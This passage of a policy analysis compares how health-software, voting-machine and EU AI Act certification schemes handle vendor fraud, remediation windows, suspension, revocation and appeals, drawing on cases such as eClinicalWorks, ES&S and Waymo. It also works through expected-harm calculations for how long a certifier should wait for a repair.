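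The certification body did not uncover the alleged deception. In 2015, Brendan Delaney, a software technician who had worked for a New York City health agency, sued on the government's behalf under a law that gives whistleblowers a share of any money recovered. The company settled in 2017, and Delaney received about $30 million.

eClinicalWorks and three of its founders agreed to pay $154.92 million. One developer paid $50,000 and two project managers paid $15,000 each. The settlement also covered allegations that the company had paid customers to promote its product. The company said it had fully cooperated with the investigation and would strengthen its compliance programme, according to Healthcare Innovation's *eClinicalWorks Will Pay $155M to Settle False Claims Act Allegations*. The settlement resolved allegations only, and no court found the company liable.

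Doctors who used certified software could claim federal incentive payments, and the government argued that eClinicalWorks had caused them to submit false claims. It therefore pursued the vendor for the money instead of treating the doctors as the wrongdoers, and its argument did not depend on revoking the certificate. The settlement terms are probably more useful to a hospital than a revocation notice. The company had to offer customers free updated versions and, if they wished to leave, transfer their data to another supplier for free. An independent organisation was to review its software quality for five years.

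A vendor can pass a test by typing in the answers only if it knows the questions. Suppose the database had 5,000 codes and the tester had picked 16 at random on the day. Software containing only 16 codes would have had about a 5% chance of recognising any of them. AI vendors can cheat in a similar way by training a model on the certification questions, which is harder to spot because the answers are spread through the model's parameters. Certification bodies should write new questions for each assessment or draw them from a large secret collection.

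ONC's current rules make it hard for a vendor under suspicion to escape by voluntarily giving up its certificate. If a developer asks to withdraw a product while ONC is examining a possible nonconformity, none of the developer's products can receive a new certificate, unless the developer had to withdraw the product to comply with the programme. The ban lasts until the developer satisfies ONC that it has put things right for affected customers. An AI scheme would need a similar rule, or a vendor could abandon one certificate and apply for another under a new product name.

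### Modems advertised as certified

The Election Assistance Commission's dispute with the voting machine manufacturer Election Systems & Software (ES&S) was about marketing, not a certificate obtained by deceit. ES&S sold a ballot scanner, the DS200, with an optional modem for sending unofficial results. The commission had certified only the version without a modem, because an internet connection could expose the machine to attack. In January 2020, two campaign groups complained about sales material that suggested the version with a modem was certified too.

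The commission's certification director, Jerome Lovato, concluded that ES&S had broken the programme's rules. According to The Fulcrum's *Federal slap on the wrist for a voting equipment maker's misleading claims*, he gave the company 15 days to plan how to withdraw the brochures and tell customers they were inaccurate. Free Speech For People (2020), one of the groups that complained, published details of his letter in August. Lovato warned that if ES&S did not comply, the commission would announce that the system no longer met its original certification, and might begin decertification or suspend the company's registration.

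ES&S replied that it had never meant to imply that the version with a modem was certified, and promised to remove references to the optional modems from its marketing. It rejected a second finding, that it had exaggerated the independent testing of its vote-counting systems, and refused to take corrective action. The company also said that some states allow modems for unofficial results and that it used many safeguards. Free Speech For People called the episode part of a pattern of deception.

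Decertifying the scanner over the brochures would have been a poor remedy, because nothing in the complaint cast doubt on the certified version. Counties that had bought that version would have lost a valid certificate, and the public would have concluded that the machine had failed a test. Requiring the company to correct the claim and inform its customers was better. That works only if the certification body enforces it, and a threat to decertify a sound product may not be believable. AI certification schemes should therefore have separate penalties for misusing a certificate, such as a temporary ban on advertising the certification.

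Similar claims are likely in AI, where a vendor may sell a dozen versions of a model under one name. The certificate for a chatbot that only answers questions could easily appear in an advertisement for a version that can also send emails and make payments. A customer who buys the more powerful version because of the advertisement bears the same risk as if the vendor had lied to the certification body. The certificate should therefore name the features it does not cover, so that buyers can check whether it applies to the version they are buying.

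### When the certifier is unreliable

A vendor's lie usually affects one product or a few related ones. A certification body that skips tests or employs unqualified assessors can put dozens of certificates in doubt, including those of vendors that followed the rules. Many of those systems may be safe, but nobody can tell from the certificates which ones are. Revoking them all would hurt honest vendors and their customers, but leaving them in place would keep any unsafe systems certified.

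Under Article 36 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 36 Changes to Notifications*, a notifying authority that acts against a notified body's designation has three months to report how this affects the certificates the body issued. The authority also sets a reasonable period for the body to suspend or withdraw any that were "unduly issued". The body must tell the AI providers affected about the change in its designation within ten days.

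Other certificates can remain valid for nine months after a full withdrawal if two conditions are met. The national authority where the vendor is based must confirm that the system poses no risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Another notified body must confirm in writing that it takes immediate responsibility for the system and must complete its assessment within 12 months of the withdrawal.

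Certificates can expire three months before the new notified body has to finish its assessment. If an authority withdraws a designation on 1 March 2029, the certificates run until 1 December, but the new body has until 1 March 2030. The national authority can close the gap by extending validity three months at a time, up to "12 months in total". It is unclear whether that limit includes the first nine months. If it does, only one extension is possible; otherwise, a certificate from a discredited body could remain valid for 21 months after the withdrawal, although the new assessment would still be due within 12.

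The rules are milder when the authority only suspends or restricts the designation. Certificates then remain valid if the authority confirms within a month that they pose no risk and sets a timetable for fixing the body's problems. They also remain valid if the authority confirms that the body will issue no relevant certificates during the suspension and states whether the body can still monitor existing ones. If the body cannot, each vendor has three months to show that another notified body has temporarily taken over.

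This assumes that another notified body has spare capacity. Suppose the failed body had certified 60 systems, and two competitors can each take on 12 extra assessments a year. They would finish 24 in time, and the remaining 36 systems would lose their certificates whether or not they were safe. With so few bodies preparing for designation, this could easily happen. A notifying authority should at least order the reassessments by the harm each system could do, rather than let the vendors with the most money go first.

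Article 36 doesn't define "unduly issued". It could mean only certificates for systems that fail the requirements, or every certificate that a certifying body issued without a proper assessment. The broader reading is safer, because an authority often cannot know whether a system fails until somebody has assessed it properly. But it could exclude most of a negligent body's certificates from the nine-month period.

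Reassessing a sample can show how widespread the problem is, but it cannot clear the remaining systems. If the authority has 15 of the 60 systems reassessed at random and all of them pass, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than ten of the 60 would fail. This would justify leaving the certificates in force while the other 45 systems are reassessed, but not skipping those reassessments, since up to nine of them could still fail.

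ONC has a simpler rule for health records software. If it revokes a certification body's or testing laboratory's status, the software's certificates normally remain valid unless the violation, such as fraud, calls their legitimacy into question. In that case, ONC reviews the facts, and if it finds the testing or certification unreliable, it publishes a notice on its website. The affected certificates then expire after 120 days unless a laboratory in good standing retests the software, if necessary, and another certification body recertifies it. ONC can extend the period if proper retesting takes longer.

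| | AI Act, Article 36 | ONC |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates that the authority considers unreliable | Suspended or withdrawn within a "reasonable period" | Valid for 120 days after a public notice, then only if recertified |
| Other certificates after the certifier loses its status | Valid for nine months, on two conditions | Remain intact |
| Extension | Three months at a time | As long as retesting requires |
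| Who learns of the problem | The vendors, the Commission and the member states | Anyone who reads ONC's website |

ONC's rule suits software that hospitals cannot do without, because it gives them and everyone else involved a fixed deadline to retest or find a replacement. The rule is risky for a system that may be dangerous, but ONC can suspend such a system's certificate at any time. The AI Act protects the public better when nobody knows whether a system is safe, since a certificate stays valid only if an authority and a new notified body both vouch for it. An AI scheme could combine the two by publishing a fixed deadline for all suspect certificates and immediately suspending those for systems that could cause serious harm.

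Under Article 36, the authority has to give its order to the body it has just found unfit. If that body has closed or will not cooperate, the article does not clearly empower anyone else to withdraw its certificates. The authority must inform its counterparts in the vendor's home country, which must take appropriate measures where necessary to avoid a risk, but those measures would apply to the system, not the certificate. Voluntary schemes can avoid this problem with a contract that names a successor and gives it the files and the power to revoke certificates.

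An honest vendor may also have to pay for a second assessment. ONC requires a certification body to refund the fees it charged for earlier certifications if its conduct makes recertification necessary. Article 36 of the AI Act has no such rule, though the Act does require notified bodies to carry liability insurance unless the member state assumes liability. A refund will not cover the sales a vendor loses while it waits for recertification, so vendors should settle the certification body's liability for those losses in the contract before they apply.

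## Setting the remediation window

When a certification body confirms a critical finding, it usually gives the vendor a remediation window, a set time to correct the fault before the certificate is at risk. If the window is too short, deployers lose a system that the vendor could have repaired, but an overly long window lets a faulty system keep harming people under a valid certificate.

### Deadlines in existing rules

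The AI Act lets the notified body decide the length of the window. Article 44(3), as the European Commission reproduces it, requires "an appropriate deadline" but doesn't set a number of days or a maximum. Since the body must give reasons for its decision, it should record how it chose the deadline. The two American programmes set more of the timetable in advance.

| Step | AI Act | ONC | Certification bodies under ONC | EAC |
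|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's first response | No set time | 30 days, adjustable | 30 days to propose a plan | 10 business days to request a chance to repair |
| Adequate plan | No set time | 90 days, extendable | 90 days to revise a rejected plan | No set time |
| Repair | "Appropriate deadline" | Date in the plan, extendable | Date in the plan | Dates in the plan, if repair is feasible before the next federal election; other passages give 15 and 30 business days |
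| Decision on the repair | No set time | No set time | No set time | 20 business days after the laboratory's report |

The ONC figures come from the Code of Federal Regulations as it stood in August 2026. A developer has 30 days to answer ONC's notice with an explanation and supporting documents. ONC can shorten or lengthen this period depending on the type of software and fault, the time needed to correct the fault, and any danger to public health or safety. The developer has 90 days from the notice to produce a plan that ONC considers adequate, and can request more time in writing.

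These 90 days cover only the planning. The developer must finish the repair by the date in the plan, and the rules don't limit how late that date can be. A developer could take a year to repair its software and still meet every deadline, if ONC approved a plan that long. ONC has some reason to allow developers time. As the National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) explains, health care providers must use certified software to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments, so ending a certificate can cost hospitals money.

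The private certification bodies that ONC authorises have less discretion. They must start suspending a certificate after 30 days if the developer has proposed no plan, after 90 days if it has not submitted a revised version of a rejected plan, and immediately if it misses the plan's completion date. Read literally, the 90-day rule arguably allows a developer to comply by submitting inadequate revisions. ONC's own procedure avoids this by requiring an adequate plan by day 90.

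The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's manual for certifying voting systems contradicts itself on how long a manufacturer has to cure defects. One passage gives the manufacturer a right to cure them within 15 business days of receiving a notice of noncompliance, but another offers an opportunity to cure "30 business days prior to decertification". The manufacturer has 10 business days to request that opportunity. These figures come from version 3.0 of the manual, which the commission's notice *NOC 26-01* (January 2026) treats as current. The commission's draft of version 3.1 repeats all three.

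The 30 business days cannot cover the whole process, because the manufacturer's 10 days to make its request and the EAC's 20 days to decide on the laboratory's report would leave no time to repair or test anything. In practice, the limit is the next federal election, since the EAC grants a request only if the manufacturer can reasonably cure the defects before then. If this means the November general elections, a manufacturer that receives a notice in December 2026 could have almost two years, while one that receives it in September 2028 would have about two months.

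Tying the remediation window to the system's next use makes sense for voting machines, though this approach ignores the local elections in between. It would also suit an AI system that marks school exams every June. Most AI systems have no such deadline, so the certification body has to weigh the harm that builds up while it waits for a fix.

The standard may change before the remediation window closes. The National Law Review describes a new health software rule that takes effect on 28 December 2026. It removes 14 certification criteria, including one for recording family health history, which ends on 1 January 2027. A developer that received a notice about that feature in mid-November 2026 would reach its 90th day in February, after the requirement had ended. An AI scheme should state in advance which edition of the standard applies to an open finding. Otherwise a vendor might delay repairing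 a dangerous fault in the hope that the next edition drops the requirement.

### What a corrective action plan must contain

ONC's rules list the minimum contents of a corrective action plan. The table applies them to an invented case, in which a certified face recognition system misses 10% of the people it should recognise at night, although the standard allows only 3%.

| What ONC requires | What the AI vendor could write |
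|---|---|
| The fault's nature, severity and extent | The system misses 10% of people at night, in every release since March |
| All potentially affected customers | All 40 shopping centres that use the system, including those that have not complained |
| How the vendor will promptly notify them | A message to each centre within two days, describing the fault and the planned repair |
| How and when it will resolve the fault, both where it appeared and for all other customers | Retraining on night images by 15 May; installation at all 40 sites by 15 June |
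| How it will ensure that the fault is resolved | A laboratory retest, then checks at five sites |
| The supporting documents it will provide | The laboratory's report and a record of the version installed at each site |
| The time frame for every part of the plan | A dated list of steps |
| Steps to prevent the fault from recurring | Night images in the tests for every future release |

Private certification bodies use a similar list without the last item. The omission is significant for AI because a vendor that retrains its model every few months can easily reintroduce an old fault.

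The EAC also requires the manufacturer's compliance plan to include an accredited laboratory's test plan and a schedule of progress reports, so the EAC can learn of a delay before the deadline passes. Neither programme's list expressly requires temporary protection while the vendor works on the repair, but an AI plan should include it. For example, the shopping centres could have a guard confirm every match at night, or stop relying on the system after dark.

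A vendor can write most of this plan before it knows the cause of the fault, but it can't give a reliable date for the repair. In the Tennessee ballot scanner case, for example, Dominion delivered its fix 38 days after the EAC opened its formal investigation, but only four days after supplying the information that led to the cause being found. A plan for an AI system should therefore set an early deadline for the diagnosis and let the certification body revise the repair date once the cause is known. If the vendor can't find the cause by the deadline, the body should plan for a long wait.

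The two programmes also divide responsibility for the repair differently. The EAC's notice must state what the manufacturer has to do to make the system compliant. According to ONC's *What is Direct Review?*, ONC may ask for specific information, but the developer is responsible for identifying the right steps. ONC's approach is better for AI certification, because a notified body that told the vendor how to retrain its model would later have to judge its own advice. The body should instead specify the result it needs, such as a miss rate below 3% at night, and the evidence it will accept.

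### Checking that the repair works

Under ONC's procedure, the developer signs an attestation that it has done everything in the plan. ONC treats this as a binding official statement and can reopen the plan if it later finds the statement was wrong. The EAC requires more evidence. An accredited laboratory must test the repaired system before the EAC decides.

An AI scheme should follow the EAC. The people who repaired a model may believe it works when they have fixed only the examples in the complaint. The laboratory should test the reported inputs first, then new inputs of the same kind that the vendor has never seen. It should also repeat the original certification tests, because retraining a model to recognise faces at night could make it worse at recognising them by day.

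The certification body needed evidence of a breach to open the case, but the burden of proof should now shift to the vendor, who should have to show that the system complies before the case is closed. In the earlier example, an identity-checking system may reject at most 1% of genuine users. Suppose the vendor's repair has brought the true rate down to 0.5%. The laboratory sets the pass mark so that a system still at 1% has at most a 5% chance of passing.

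| Trials | Most wrongful rejections allowed | Chance that the repaired system passes |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 29% |
| 2,000 | 12 | 79% |
| 3,000 | 20 | 92% |

A small retest would therefore fail most good repairs. If the laboratory can run 200 trials a day, 3,000 trials take 15 working days, which the remediation window has to include.

The certification body should also limit the number of attempts. If a vendor submits five repairs and each leaves the system at exactly 1%, the chance that one will pass by luck is up to 23%. A vendor that fails a retest should have to explain what it has changed before it can try again.

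A repair can pass a laboratory test before customers have received it. When ONC's certification bodies check health software in the field, they must normally observe it in live use with real data. An AI certification body could do the same at a few randomly chosen sites, after comparing file hashes or the model's answers to confirm that the repaired version is running. The finding should stay open until every affected deployer has either received the repair or stopped using the system.

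### How long it is worth waiting

The right length for a remediation window depends on what deployers would use if the certificate were revoked. Suppose a certification body thinks there is a 70% chance that a reported fault in a certified system is real. The system causes 20 harms a month if the fault is real and 6 if it isn't. If the body revokes the certificate, deployers will switch to a substitute process that causes 8 harms a month, and the switch itself will cause 15 more.

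The expected harm from keeping the system is:

0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 6 = 15.8 harms a month

If the repair takes T months, waiting for it results in 15.8T harms, while switching results in 8T + 15. Waiting is therefore better if T is less than 15 / 7.8, or about 1.9 months.

| Probability that the fault is real | Expected harms a month if the system stays in use | Longest repair worth waiting for |
|---|---|---|
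| 10% | 7.4 | No limit |
| 50% | 13.0 | 3.0 months |
| 70% | 15.8 | 1.9 months |
| 95% | 19.3 | 1.3 months |

At 10%, the system is still safer than the substitute on average, so the certification body should not make deployers switch, however long the repair takes. The window should get shorter as the evidence gets stronger, so a certification body that sets a deadline based on early evidence should say that it may bring the date forward.

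A short delay can also be worthwhile if it produces better evidence. Suppose the repair will take four months, so switching now (47 expected harms) is better than waiting for the repair (about 63). If a conclusive test takes two weeks, the certification body could wait for the result and tell deployers to switch only if the fault is real. This lowers the expected harms to about 44. If the test takes more than about 25 days, switching now is better.

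A conclusive test may be hard to design. The fault adds 14 harms in 2 million decisions, or one in about 143,000. A laboratory testing random cases would need roughly 430,000 of them to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault cause harm at least once. It would instead have to search for the conditions that trigger the fault and test the repair under those conditions.

Restricting the certificate can be better than waiting or revoking it. Suppose that 12 of the 14 extra harms occur in the one-tenth of decisions that are about children, and that the other harms, including those caused by switching, are spread evenly. In the children's cases, the system is expected to cause 9 harms a month. The substitute is expected to cause 0.8 a month, plus a one-time 1.5 from switching. Moving those cases to the substitute is therefore worthwhile if the repair will take more than about six days. In all other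 cases, the system is expected to cause 6.8 harms a month and the substitute 7.2, so deployers should keep using the system for them.

ONC forbids its certification bodies from narrowing a certificate while the software is under a corrective action plan. This stops a developer from escaping a finding by dropping the faulty feature from its certificate. An AI scheme can also prevent this by letting the certification body impose a restriction but keeping the finding open until the vendor has resolved it.

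The model assumes that deployers stop using the system once its certificate is revoked, but Article 44 does not require them to. If the deployers that switch handle only 40% of the decisions, the limit stays at 1.9 months because the drawbacks and benefits of switching shrink by the same proportion. But revocation then prevents much less harm, and could even increase it if the vendor abandons a repair because it no longer has a certificate to save.

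The model also gives every harm equal weight, regardless of who suffers it. Twenty delayed loan decisions are not as bad as 20 missed tumours, and a fault that falls entirely on one ethnic group may be unacceptable even if the total is small. The model assumes that the substitute can handle 2 million decisions a month and that returning to the repaired system causes no harm. If returning causes another 15 harms, the limit doubles to about 3.8 months.

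The model also omits the effect on other vendors. If certification bodies always wait for repairs, vendors have less reason to find faults before they apply for a certificate. This is a reason to set windows shorter than the calculated length, at least for faults that a competent vendor would have caught.

The calculation is still useful despite these gaps. A certification body will rarely know the probability that a fault is real to within ten percentage points, but it can check whether its decision would be the same at 50% and 95%. In this example, it should wait for a one-month repair but not a four-month one at either probability.

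### When to extend, refuse or shorten a window

ONC decides extension requests case by case, and the developer must justify them in writing. A three-week wait for a slot at the accredited laboratory would be a good reason, particularly if a temporary restriction already keeps people safe. The vendor having moved its engineers to another product is a poor reason.

Short extensions are dangerous because each one can look justified. In the example, a vendor that has missed its deadline asks for one more month. Waiting will lead to 15.8 expected harms, whereas switching now will lead to 8 + 15 = 23, so the extension seems right. The comparison gives the same result a month later, and would even if the fault were certain. If the vendor ends up taking six months, the expected total is about 95 harms, compared with 63 if deployers had switched at the start.

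The certification body can avoid this by comparing the break-even limit with the time it expects the repair to take, not the time the vendor requests. If a vendor promised one month and has already taken three, its promise of one more month deserves little weight. The body should ask for evidence of progress, such as a version that already passes some of the tests. When it grants the first extension, it should also set a final date that the vendor cannot move without new facts.

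The two American programmes give different grounds for refusing a remediation window. The EAC should refuse if the manufacturer cannot reasonably cure the defects before the next federal election. If a new system has failed its first certification, the EAC will refuse only if the manufacturer's plan is inadequate or offers no viable remedy. This leniency makes sense because voters do not yet depend on a new system. ONC can propose to end a certificate without waiting for a repair if it concludes that the fault cannot be cured.

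An AI certification body should also refuse a remediation window if the vendor lied to get its certificate and the lie affected the outcome, because repairing the system doesn't make the rest of the vendor's certification file trustworthy.

Once a window is open, the certification body should shorten it if new evidence shows that the fault is more likely or more harmful than the body first thought, or if the vendor stops cooperating. Under its rules, ONC can propose to end a certificate if the vendor breaks its corrective action plan, and it can suspend a dangerous product's certificate while the window is still open.

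### Repeated faults and faults that nobody can repair

If each fault has its own remediation window, a system can be in breach most of the time. With a 90-day window, a system that has three faults in a year could be in breach for nine months without the vendor missing a deadline. Certification schemes should limit the total time a system may spend in breach in any 12 months, as well as the time allowed for each repair.

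When a fault returns, the certification body should check whether it has the same cause. If it does, the first repair failed, and the vendor should get only the time left from the first window. Three unrelated faults may point to a wider problem, such as a vendor that doesn't test its releases properly. The corrective action plan should then also cover the vendor's quality management system, because repairing the faults one at a time would not fix the wider problem. The certification body should avoid punishing vendors for finding their own faults, since a vendor that reports and repairs five minor faults in a year may well be safer than one that reports none.

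Some faults cannot be repaired, so giving the vendor more time will not help. Researchers may publish an attack with no known defence, or a model may perform badly on a group for whom there is too little training data. In these cases, the certification body should restrict the certificate to uses that the fault does not affect, if there are any, and otherwise revoke it. It may delay when the revocation takes effect, but only for as long as deployers need to find a replacement.

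A system may also be impossible to repair because its vendor has gone out of business or stopped supporting it. The January notice from the U.S. Election Assistance Commission (EAC) introduced a process for rescinding old voting systems' certificates, but only if the manufacturer no longer supports the system and no jurisdiction uses it in federal elections. An unsupported machine that one county still uses in those elections therefore keeps its certificate. If someone finds a serious fault in it, the EAC can send a notice of noncompliance, but there may be nobody to write a compliance plan.

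This situation may be more common in AI, where a supplier can retire a model long before a four-year certificate expires. The vendor could then have a working system that it can no longer retrain. Certification bodies should require vendors to report the end of support as soon as they know the date, and treat a critical finding after that date as impossible to repair unless another company takes over support.

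### Repairs that need a new assessment

Under a literal reading of the AI Act, almost every repair of a critical finding is a substantial modification, because the vendor did not plan it at the initial assessment and it is meant to affect compliance. That triggers a new assessment, which may take longer than the repair. If the vendor needs one month to retrain a model and the notified body needs three to assess it, the vendor cannot meet a two-month window.

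The American programmes avoid much of this problem. The EAC's compliance plan includes the laboratory's test of the modified system, so the manufacturer does not have to reapply for certification. Under ONC's rules, a new version of health software can keep the old version's certified status. The certification body reviews the developer's attestation and decides whether the changes have harmed any certified capability. This review is quick, but for a retrained AI model it relies too much on the developer, who may not know what else has changed.

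A notified body could follow the EAC by designing the retest to serve also as the new assessment. The retest would examine everything the repair could affect and rely on earlier results for the rest, as the Commission's "Blue Guide" permits. For a narrow repair, such as a corrected threshold, the body may decide that a supplement to the certificate is enough. It should decide this when it approves the plan, so the vendor knows from the start which tests to expect.

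If a change the vendor made after certification caused the fault, the quickest repair is sometimes to reinstall the certified version. This should restore compliance within days, and the notified body only has to confirm that the vendor has done it. The vendor can then develop its new version without a deadline. Reinstalling doesn't help if the certified version also has the fault or lacks a vital security fix.

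A remediation window is unsuitable if the vendor has to replace the whole model, because the replacement is in effect a new product and its assessment could take as long as the first one. The notified body should not leave the old certificate in force for that period unless the old system is safer than the available substitutes. If early tests show that the new model is clearly safer, existing deployers could reasonably be allowed to install it before the full assessment ends, much as the US Election Assistance Commission allows urgent modifications to voting systems before an election. But Article 43(4) of the AI Act has no such exception, so lawmakers would have to create one.

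### Sales and the certification mark during the window

Sales can continue during the remediation window under both American programmes. A voting system stays certified, so the manufacturer can keep selling it with the EAC's mark. Health software developers can keep selling a product as certified while they carry out a corrective action plan, unless ONC or a certification body suspends the certificate. Article 44 of the AI Act has no rule on sales during the window.

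There is a good case for treating new customers differently from existing ones. Existing deployers face switching costs, which are the only reason to keep using a system that is probably worse than the substitute. A new customer has no such costs and can choose the substitute from the start. In the worked example, it would compare 15.8 harms a month from the faulty system with 8 from the substitute, so it has no reason to buy the faulty system, however soon the repair arrives. The same is true whenever the probability that the fault is real exceeds one in seven. The customer may also be able to wait and buy the repaired version. Each new sale before the repair also gives the vendor another deployer to notify and supply with the repair.

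A ban on sales can be unfair if the finding turns out to be wrong, and a small vendor may need the income to pay for the repair. Customers may also have no better substitute. A less drastic rule would let the vendor keep selling if it told every buyer about the open finding in writing before the sale. ONC's plans must cover existing customers who may be affected, but the list of required contents does not mention prospective ones.

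Use of the certification mark needs a stricter rule than sales, because an advertisement with the mark implies that the certification body has no known objection to the system. Once the body confirms a critical finding, the vendor should stop using the mark in new advertising until the repair passes its retest. The vendor could still tell anyone who asks that the system holds a certificate with an open finding. Existing deployers would not have to remove labels or change their contracts, since their certificate remains valid.

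Vendors with minor nonconformities should be able to keep selling the system and using the mark. If they lost the mark over every small fault, they would have a strong reason to hide faults from the certification body, which would then take longer to learn about serious ones.

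## Suspending or revoking the certificate, and hearing the appeal

If a vendor does not fix a critical finding in time, or never had the chance to, the certification body must decide what to do with the certificate. Under Article 44(3) of the AI Act, a notified body's choice between restricting, suspending and withdrawing a certificate must be proportionate. In EU law, a measure is proportionate if it suits its aim, goes no further than necessary and does not impose a burden out of proportion to its benefit. A notified body that withdraws a certificate should therefore be able to explain why restricting or suspending it would not have protected people well enough.

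### Choosing the measure

A restriction suits a fault that affects only some uses of a system. If a face recognition system misses too many people at night but meets the standard by day, the certification body can limit the certificate to daytime use. This works only if deployers can tell when they are outside the permitted use. A shopping centre can tell when it is dark, but it could not follow a restriction that excluded teenagers, because its cameras record everyone who walks past. If deployers cannot follow a restriction, the danger remains and the blame shifts from the vendor to them.

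Suspension suits a serious danger that the certification body has not yet proved, or one that the vendor is already fixing. It is easier to justify than revocation because the body can lift it, but some customers will switch to a competitor permanently. Neither Article 44 nor ONC's rules for health records software limits how long a suspension can last. After a year, a suspension has done most of the harm of a revocation, although the certification body may have needed only a reasonable belief to impose it. An AI scheme should therefore give the body a deadline, perhaps 90 days after the suspension begins, to lift it, start revocation proceedings or justify an extension in writing.

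Revocation is for cases where waiting would serve no purpose, because the fault cannot be repaired, the vendor refuses to cooperate, or the vendor lied about something that decided the outcome.

For voting systems, the decertification chapter of the EAC's *Testing and Certification Program Manual Version 3.0* has no intermediate step between full certification and decertification. The closest is a public warning that the system may no longer comply, like the one the EAC threatened to issue in its dispute with ES&S over modems. County officials must then decide for themselves whether to trust a machine that is still certified. Leaving that decision to deployers is a poor model for AI, because most of them know less about the fault than the certification body does.

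Under the EAC's *NOC 26 01 EOL Certification Review* (2026), rescinding a voting system's certificate at the end of the system's life is not a punishment and does not invalidate the earlier certification. An AI scheme could rescind certificates on the same terms when vendors retire old releases. It should refuse to do so while a release is under investigation, or vendors would retire faulty products to avoid a finding.

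The certification body must give reasons for whichever measure it chooses. Article 44 does not specify what the reasons must contain, but a notified body could follow the EAC's list for decertification decisions. The EAC must address each area of noncompliance it investigated and each issue the manufacturer raised. It must also state the facts and requirements behind the decision, explain its reasoning and attach any document that the manufacturer has not seen in the investigation report. An AI certification body should also explain why it rejected milder measures, because an appeal is likely to focus on those reasons.

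### A restriction in practice: Waymo

In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) restricted a government permit, rather than a certificate, when it barred Waymo's driverless robotaxis from all freeways in the state. The DMV found that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

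On 11 November, the DMV changed Waymo's permit to bar its driverless cars from California freeways after two incidents, described by Potter (2026) in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a closed section of US Route 101. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo could still carry passengers on city streets and test on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel. It also chose to pause its driverless freeway rides in other states, according to Sataua (2026) in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*.

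The restriction is easy to follow and check, because a car's software can identify which road it is on and the public can see a violation. It also preserves most of the service. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, so taking its cars off every road might have caused more injuries than it prevented. But that figure is an average and doesn't show that the cars are safe near a road crew on a freeway. City streets have roadworks too, so the restriction reduces the danger but doesn't remove it.

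Waymo had already had a chance to repair the fault. It paused freeway rides in May after similar incidents and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June. The November incidents happened despite those corrections and an earlier restriction. The DMV will lift the ban only when Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. After a failed repair, a certification body could reasonably do the same and ask for evidence about the whole group of related situations as well as the one in the original complaint.

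A certification body that copied this restriction would have less power than the DMV to enforce it. Waymo must obey the DMV because it needs a permit to operate, but a vendor whose certificate no longer covered freeways could keep driving on them unless a law or contract required certification for that use.

### How ONC suspends and terminates certificates

ONC has a more detailed procedure. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, it can suspend a certificate over a suspected serious risk without first hearing the developer. The suspension notice must explain the decision, provide the supporting information, describe the consequences and give instructions for an appeal. From the date in the notice, the developer must stop selling the software as certified. It must also tell all customers who may be affected. ONC can cancel the suspension once it no longer believes the risk exists.

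Termination, ONC's word for revocation, normally begins with a proposal. The table shows how long the process can take if both sides use all the time they are allowed and every notice arrives the day it is sent.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | ONC proposes to terminate the certificate |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to respond |
| 40 | ONC decides to terminate |
| 50 | Last day for the developer to state that it intends to appeal |
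| 80 | Last day to file the appeal itself, with all documents |
| 110 | A hearing officer decides the appeal |

ONC can take longer than 30 days on a complex case, and the two sides can agree on a later date for the hearing officer's decision. If the developer ignores the proposal, ONC can terminate the certificate after ten days, and the termination takes effect ten days after the developer receives the notice.

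Ten days is a short time for a developer to explain a complicated technical fault, but the developer should know the case by then, because it has usually received at least one earlier notice and had 30 days to answer it. An AI certification body that wants to revoke a certificate without those steps should allow more time.

Read literally, the rules also let a developer keep selling software as certified for up to 40 days after ONC decides to terminate its certification. The termination takes effect only when the time for appealing has run out or the appeal has failed, and the ban on selling the software as certified during an appeal starts only when the developer requests one. ONC can prevent such sales by suspending the certificate, but only if the software may be dangerous. An AI scheme should stop them on the day of the decision.

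### Banning the vendor's other products

ONC's ban on new certificates stops developers from escaping an investigation by withdrawing a product. It also applies to any developer whose certificate ONC suspends or terminates, though the rules do not end the certificates that the developer's other products already hold. The same ban takes effect immediately when a private certification body withdraws a certificate because the software does not conform.

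The ban can extend to products in which nobody has found a fault. Suppose a company sells a patient record system and a separate program for booking appointments. If ONC suspends the record system's certificate because it reasonably believes the system may be dangerous, the company cannot certify a new booking program either, even though nobody has found anything wrong with that program and ONC has not yet proved a fault in the record system.

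AI schemes should match the scope of a ban to its cause. If several products use the same model, a dangerous fault in one is a good reason to stop certifying the others until someone has tested them for it. A fault in a component unrelated to the model is not a reason to stop certifying the others. If the vendor lied, all its applications are suspect, and a general ban is justified.

### Whether an appeal pauses the decision

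A certification body may suspend or revoke a certificate wrongly, and an appeal takes time. If the decision takes effect immediately, a blameless vendor may lose its customers before it wins its appeal. But pausing the decision during an appeal gives every vendor a reason to appeal, even those with no chance of winning.

| | ONC | EAC | AI Act, Article 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status during the appeal | A suspended product stays suspended; a terminated one keeps its certificate, but the developer may not sell it as certified | The system stays decertified | Not specified |
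| Time to appeal | 10 days to state the intention, then 30 days to file | 20 days | Not specified |
| Who decides | A hearing officer | Two or more commissioners, or people they designate | Not specified |
| What the vendor must show | ONC misapplied its rules or gave too little support for its decision | The system met all requirements, by clear and convincing evidence | Not specified |
| Time for the decision | 30 days, unless the parties agree otherwise | No limit | Not specified |

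Whether a pause is worthwhile depends on how often appeals succeed. The trade-off between wrongly revoking a good certificate (W) and wrongly leaving a bad one in place (L) applies here too, with both harms now counted per month. If p is the chance that the appeal will succeed, pausing the decision is better if:

p × W > (1 − p) × L

If one appeal in five succeeds, pausing the revocation makes sense only if a month of wrongful revocation (W) is more than four times as harmful as a month with a bad certificate (L). If two in five succeed, the threshold falls to 1.5 times. For a system that can injure people, W will rarely be that much larger than L, so the EAC's rule is the better starting point. The calculation is less clear for a small vendor with only enough money for three months. W becomes very large if the company fails before the appeal is decided, because a later win will not reopen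 it.

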